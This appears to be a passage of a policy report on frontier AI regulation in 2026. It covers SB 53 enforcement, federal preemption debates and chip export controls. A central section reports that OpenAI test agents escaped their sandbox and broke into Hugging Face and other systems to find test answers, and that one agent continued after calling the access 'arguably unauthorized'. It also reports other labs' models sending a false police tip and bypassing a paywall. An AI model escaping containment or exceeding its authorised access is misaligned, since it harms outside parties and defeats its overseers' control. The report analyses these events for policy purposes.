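OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

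The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought they were unambiguous.

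The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, the complaint had led to no penalty or public finding. The lawsuit California filed in November concerns the July intrusion, not the complaint.

The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. California's SB 53 does not stop a developer from doing all three. It also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk. New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which may make vague frameworks harder to defend. In either state, a developer can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the change and a justification.

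Because SB 53 required OpenAI to publish its framework and a report on the model, an outside group could compare them within days. Before 2026, breaking such a promise would probably have led only to bad publicity, but now it can lead to a penalty. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### Checking what companies report

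SB 53 gives California few ways to detect violations on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law requires no audit, creates no dedicated regulator and gives the state no power to prohibit a model's release.

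SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities. If the company retaliates, a judge can quickly issue an order that stays in force during an appeal. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work gets weaker protection from California's general whistleblower law.

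CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the state removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. Its auditors will assess whether a developer complies with the state's law, which could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex much faster than a lawsuit. However, the company chooses and hires the auditor, and confirming that a company followed its framework does not show that the framework was good enough.

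Two recent studies defend the decision to start with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards. But it argues that California still needs better ways to verify them. It concludes that the state must strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One member of the writing group now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and another now works at Anthropic, which the law covers.

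In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, Bailey (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This pace is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave testing to developers, since outside evaluators can change their methods just as quickly.

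### Where federal law stands

Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and states that resist could lose federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace existing and future state rules. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

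Federal proposals grew tougher over the summer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in some emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working off-switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, $20 million is about a seventh of daily revenue. Such a company might still profit from defying the order if the model brought in more than $20 million a day.

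In September a group of senators discussed a broader bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

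Democrats have proposed their own plans. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argues in an interview that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). A bill from Schatz and Senator Mark Warner would reportedly set penalties of $250,000 per violation per day, which would exceed California's maximum penalty on the fifth day. In October a House Democrat released a draft proposal that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, with the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By early December none of these proposals had become law.

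Federal AI measures are mostly voluntary. Under an executive order from June 2026, companies may give the government access to models before release. In October, the White House and some leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomes it as a step towards an industry that sets its own standards, but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. A company may lose the government's goodwill by breaking a voluntary commitment, but doing so is not illegal.

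The federal government can still act forcefully. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. No state has a tool as fast or as powerful, although federal officials improvised this one from an export law rather than an AI safety law.

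### One federal rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single federal rule, such as Frazier and Thierer in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. These states do have a lot of influence. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. That would extend the standard to states such as Texas, whose voters have no say in it.

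The other complaint is about cost. In Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares complying with separate state laws to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats had to stop at one tollbooth after another. The comparison fits state AI law as a whole, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, but it fits the three frontier laws less well because they share definitions and thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three also let a developer meet some of its duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists.

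Most opponents of an override do not oppose federal law. In September 2026 a coalition that included ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, as a minimum that states could exceed. It warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. CSIS adds that states work as test beds. The strictest bills failed, the moderate ones passed, and Congress can now see which rules companies are able to follow. A single national rule adopted in 2025 would have ended this testing before Illinois tried mandatory audits.

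For preventing catastrophic harm, whether Congress should override the state laws depends on what the federal law would contain. States cannot control exports, negotiate with China or bring the intelligence agencies into an evaluation. A federal law that required tests and let the government block a release would probably protect people better than all three state laws together, even if it replaced them. If Congress overrode the states and relied on the Joint Commitment instead, it would remove the only binding American rules written to prevent catastrophic harm from AI.

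## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the models to do this. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the European Commission was three weeks from gaining its enforcement powers over AI models. The incident was a near miss, meaning that it did limited harm but could have become much worse. It showed which laws apply when a model harms an outsider without being instructed to.

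### The intrusion and its discovery

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. They left the isolated environment meant to contain them and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first break-in to 9 July, when an agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Agents turned to Hugging Face the next day. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

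About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July update that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. There are no known injuries, and no known loss is close to the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

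Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", says that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that its investigators connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July, and that it then notified Hugging Face. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face had dealt with the attack days before OpenAI understood that its own models had carried it out. By then, other agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

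### Other companies, other intrusions

OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Other cases involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

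Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, describes further incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and one in which another bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

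Some of these events, such as a compromised health database, are far more serious than others, such as a bypassed paywall. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. But the number of companies involved makes it hard to blame the problem on one careless laboratory.

### Whose intent counts

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have broken this law, and indictments or sanctions would eventually have followed. But an AI model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove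 that OpenAI or its staff had the intent.

The case for prosecution starts with OpenAI deliberately telling highly capable models with reduced safeguards to hack, in an environment that turned out not to be isolated. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. In early July, OpenAI dealt with a related security incident and then restarted the tests. American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. A prosecutor could accuse OpenAI of such wilful blindness.

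Showing that nobody wanted to harm Hugging Face would not be enough for OpenAI either. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the United States. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required intent only for the access, not for the damage. The current Act still contains offences that do not require intent to cause damage.

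However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to do so. OpenAI meant them to attack practice targets in a closed environment. Failing to close it properly may have been negligent or even reckless, but the Act requires intent. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not easily for purpose. Knowledge within OpenAI was also scattered. The company says that the leaders who handled the early July incident did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in May. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but they are more reluctant to find an intent that no single employee had.

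While attacking Hugging Face, one of the agents also wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Such a message would be strong evidence of guilt if an employee had written it, but coming from a model, it shows at most that OpenAI could have discovered the attack sooner by reading its own logs.

Based on the public facts, the argument against a conviction looks stronger. Requiring intent also makes sense, because the Act could otherwise make a criminal of a programmer whose faulty web crawler opened the wrong page.

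British law comes closer to covering a reckless developer. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, simple hacking requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Recklessness about the damage is enough for the offences of impairing a computer or causing serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security. A person who causes an act counts as having done it, and the worst cases carry life imprisonment. But the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised, and the case needs a significant link with the United Kingdom. A developer that discovered its models attacking a British hospital and let the test continue might well be guilty, but one that failed to notice the attack probably would not be.

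Both statutes therefore treat a company more leniently if its staff do not know what its models are doing. That may be fair as criminal law, but it gives developers no reason to watch their models more closely.

Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which does not require intent, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Instead, it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its cybersecurity tools.

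### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents". Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. KQED concluded that the law excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running, and that OpenAI therefore did not have to report the intrusion to the state.

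California could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that their conduct revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report, so a company that wants to stay silent can rely on this legal uncertainty.

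The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report every result would swamp officials and might discourage testing. This reason no longer holds once a model has left the test and entered another company's computers. A better definition could exempt what happens inside a test but require a report whenever a model affects outside systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

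Congress may repeat the mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, names the incident as an example. It would require reports of some events that SB 53 omits, including a loss of control without injuries. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

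State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but that the work is unfinished because AI keeps changing. Even a reportable incident might have stayed out of public view, because SB 53 requires developers to notify the Office of Emergency Services but not the public. California's data-breach law requires disclosure by the company that suffered the breach, but not by the company whose models caused it.

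### A model that was never for sale

The main difficulty in Europe is that the most active model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

OpenAI could argue that the exemption fits exactly, because it was testing an unreleased model and had planned to do so in isolation. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That describes a trial that a company arranges, such as trying out a hiring tool on actual job applicants, so a laboratory test would not become a real-world trial if its containment failed.

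The opposing argument is that legislators exempted laboratory work because it should not affect the public, but these models acted on the live systems of real companies. The Act's duty to reduce risks from development would also mean much less if everything before release were exempt. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Andrš considers the question especially important because AI systems may create their own successors, and much of that work would happen inside a company.

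Recital 97 of the Act gives this second reading some support. Under it, a provider's own model can count as on the market when the provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as they do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial products might therefore be covered. The case for covering a research prototype taking a test is weaker, although an agent that reached personal records could affect the rights of the people in them.

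The more natural reading seems to be that the exemption covers the prototype. OpenAI has a weaker claim to the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it named, if that model was already on the European market. Even without the exemption, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if it was a "serious incident", which the Act defines by results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It is uncertain whether the damage at Hugging Face was serious enough.

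No court has settled these points, but the AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about incidents. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so officials had grounds to question them without first deciding whether the Act covered the prototype.

### The first official responses

American state officials moved faster, using laws that do not mention AI. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion and of any earlier ones, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. None of the 15 states had its own frontier AI law.

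They also asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Stopping would have removed the immediate danger, but developers also use such tests to learn whether a model has become dangerous, and the EU requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models. A letter also cannot compel a company to stop. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and monitoring its models' reasoning more closely.

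The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. California had already opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

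### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The front page of the complaint lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal bases, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine about conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community.

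California's main factual claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant supervision, but according to the complaint it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. This claim avoids the problem of criminal intent because the state can rely on what people at OpenAI said and did, without having to show that anyone wanted the attack.

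In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman said the company takes the problem seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. Similar failures at other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that the problem is difficult, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that the company misled people about its precautions.

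The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. Counting each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face would raise it to $42.5 million. For deception, a court could count misleading statements or the people who received them, which could make the total far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI could therefore owe more under an old consumer law than under SB 53, even though SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

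California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices the state is challenging. Those profits may be hard to calculate because the main model was a research prototype that was not for sale.

California's request for court-ordered changes is the most important one for preventing a catastrophe. A judge who found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to remove the danger, for example by improving its containment or accepting outside monitoring. Such an order would work much like an ex ante rule, but it would bind only one company and come only after a harmful event and a lawsuit. The state also has to persuade the court that the doctrine applies. Nuisance normally requires an effect on a considerable number of people, and the July attack mainly hit one company. California argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

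The advocacy groups that listed the other incidents had filed their own suit four days earlier, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They sued under the same Unfair Competition Law and are seeking court orders against all five companies. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property themselves, but the Attorney General does not have to. Both cases are at an early stage, and it is not yet clear whether a court will order a developer to change how it tests its models.

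California also had the advantage that OpenAI is based in San Francisco, within easy reach of a court order.

### What officials know

Officials have so far relied heavily on what the companies tell them. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, even a regulator with subpoena power has been unable to find out how often OpenAI lost control of its models.

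The independent review also had limits. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May and gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. The review period therefore excluded the early warnings that OpenAI missed and the later attack on OpenAI itself.

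In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that Google, Meta and others might also have had them. Google and Meta later confirmed intrusions of their own. A company that voluntarily publishes a detailed report also gives prosecutors and private lawyers material for a lawsuit. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

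Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, and it caught the intruders within days. A small library or clinic might never have noticed them. If a dangerous model stays inside the company that built it, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm.

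## Moving AI development abroad: offshore computing and chip export controls

A developer that wanted to avoid the Californian courts could try to do its riskiest work in another country. Chinese companies already train AI models in data centres outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, where they can use American chips that US rules keep out of China. This is the best evidence of how easily AI development can cross borders, although the companies went abroad to get chips, not to escape a safety law.

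### How Chinese companies train models abroad

A company does not need to own the chips that train its models. Engineers in Beijing can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, run the training there and download the finished model as a file, without the chips ever entering China.

Southeast Asia suits this arrangement because it has land and electricity, and its governments are eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

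The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their newest language models in the region. The same month, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, to Indonesia. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai company.

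There is also technical evidence in the models themselves. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern can survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces matching Blackwell chips in six open-weight models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies match an older Nvidia generation. The researchers confirmed two of the Blackwell matches on real chips, including the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

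The traces identify the kind of chip that created the initial numbers, which probably also did the training. But as Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, they do not show where the training happened, who owned the chips or whether anyone broke the law. The companies could have rented the chips legally in Malaysia or used smuggled ones in China.

### Smuggling and the people who police it

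Smugglers get chips by lying about who will use them or where they will go, then send them to China without a licence. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of servers worth about $390 million. That December, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

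Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip cost roughly $30,000, the Texas case involved about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the middle estimate.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025. An officer can visit a data centre and count its servers if the host government agrees, but one person cannot keep up with the region's rapid data-centre construction. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of punishment is probably low, and the gain from a successful shipment is high because Chinese buyers pay a premium for chips they cannot get legally.

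### Extending the rules to rented chips

Until November 2026, American rules mainly restricted who could receive advanced chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy them, even for its own data centre abroad. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese company, people in the industry generally treated the arrangement as legal.

Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The owner of an existing data centre also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers.

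| Who gets or uses the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer in China | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence |
| A Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Needs a licence | Still needs a licence |
| A foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Generally treated as legal without a licence | Needs a licence |
| Any non-American company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No licence in practice | Needs a licence |

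The older rentals may have been legally riskier than companies thought. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, but calls those claims contestable.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, those chips would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. A Chinese company that stays below the limit can do useful work, but it cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The Indonesian data centre in the Wall Street Journal's report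 had several times the capacity the limit allows.

A company might try to split a training run between several data centres. The rule would cover this because it counts data centres together if they share work over a network. But a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use, and the operator of one data centre may not know what its customer rents from another. BIS requires suppliers to investigate their customers' ownership for this reason.

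The rule also exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. The same chips can run a recommendation system or train a language model, so inspectors would need to see what a customer runs as well as who the customer is.

### Making a foreign data centre obey

American officials cannot shut down a data centre in Malaysia, but they can stop it from getting more chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong because operators must keep buying newer chips to stay competitive, and no other company's chips match Nvidia's best. It would be much weaker if an operator already had all the chips it wanted, or if Chinese manufacturers caught up.

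BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or their access to chips.

Companies and banks reacted before the rule appeared. On 12 November, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing power abroad. A day later, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' estimates that about half of financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled. CNA reported that the Malaysian government told data centres to comply with the American rules.

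Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new restrictions endanger projects that depend on Chinese customers. Malaysia told operators to obey the restrictions anyway, which is good evidence that one country's law can control work abroad when that country controls something the work needs. It is too early to know how many operators will comply, because the deadline for existing data centres has not passed.

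American policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips directly to China. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, but now they consider each application separately. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Chinese companies have less reason to rent computing power abroad when they can buy good chips at home.

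US chip export controls are meant to protect American military and technological advantages. They do not require a developer to test a model or keep it under control, and an American company can train a dangerous model on the same chips without a licence.

Still, a safety law could borrow from the chip export controls. If a country required licences only for large training runs on its own territory, a developer could avoid the requirement by renting chips abroad, as Chinese companies did to avoid the chip controls. A law could prevent this by covering any training run by a company headquartered in the country, wherever the chips are. To avoid the law, the company would then have to move its headquarters as well as its computing.

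### Threats to leave and actual moves

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that an AI developer facing burdensome safety audits might move to a country with fewer rules. It compares such companies to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast, but it gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason.

The best-known threat came from OpenAI in May 2023, when Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the remark as an example of how companies resist regulation. Within days Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company has since signed the EU's code of practice. In 2024 OpenAI also warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so that warning was never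 tested. OpenAI stayed after California passed the weaker SB 53.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, but released them in Europe the following year. Meta's main complaint in 2024 was about privacy law. Neither company was objecting to a rule against catastrophic harm, and neither moved its developers. Withholding a product protects Europeans from some direct risks, but the company can still train the model and use it elsewhere.

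Companies do sometimes move abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that built an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Observers generally attributed the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and to the difficulty of selling Chinese software abroad. When Meta agreed to buy the company that December, the Chinese government began examining whether the deal complied with China's export controls. Moving was unusually easy for Manus because it built its agent on other companies' models and did not need huge data centres of its own.

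Clear evidence shows that companies rent computing abroad, hold back products and sometimes move for commercial or political reasons. The evidence that frontier developers move because of safety rules is much weaker and consists mostly of warnings from companies that oppose those rules. Existing safety laws are too new and too mild to test these warnings properly. A company would be very unlikely to leave California to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might consider leaving to avoid a two-year ban on training.

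### What keeps developers in place

Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, apply to companies that sell AI models in a jurisdiction, even if they develop them elsewhere. A company that moved its laboratory abroad would still have to comply with these laws unless it also stopped selling to customers there.

Chip export controls also give developers a reason to stay in the United States. Companies headquartered there are exempt from the new licence for Singapore and the other four countries if they file monthly reports. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape an American safety law would lose that exemption and need the US government's permission to import advanced chips.

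A frontier data centre also needs a lot of electricity and takes years to build. Researchers may not want to move their families, and those who refuse can easily find work at a nearby competitor. Investors who put billions of dollars into an American company want courts they trust. A company could still move, but a safety rule would have to cost it a great deal before moving became cheaper.

Weak laws alone do not seem to attract frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions it examined were in binding law. Developers therefore have many lightly regulated places to choose from, yet the most capable models still come mostly from the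 United States and China. The study deliberately chose places without a frontier developer, so it cannot measure how much regulation affects location. But if light regulation were enough to attract frontier developers, at least one of these places would probably have one by now.

A company can move the training and internal use of its models abroad more easily than its headquarters or customers. It could keep its staff in California, train a model in rented data centres abroad, and use it there without selling it. Relocation is therefore most likely to undermine rules about unreleased models.

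### The game between companies and regulators

A threat to leave can work even if the company never goes. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other's choices. Within one country, the game has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company complies or evades the rule.
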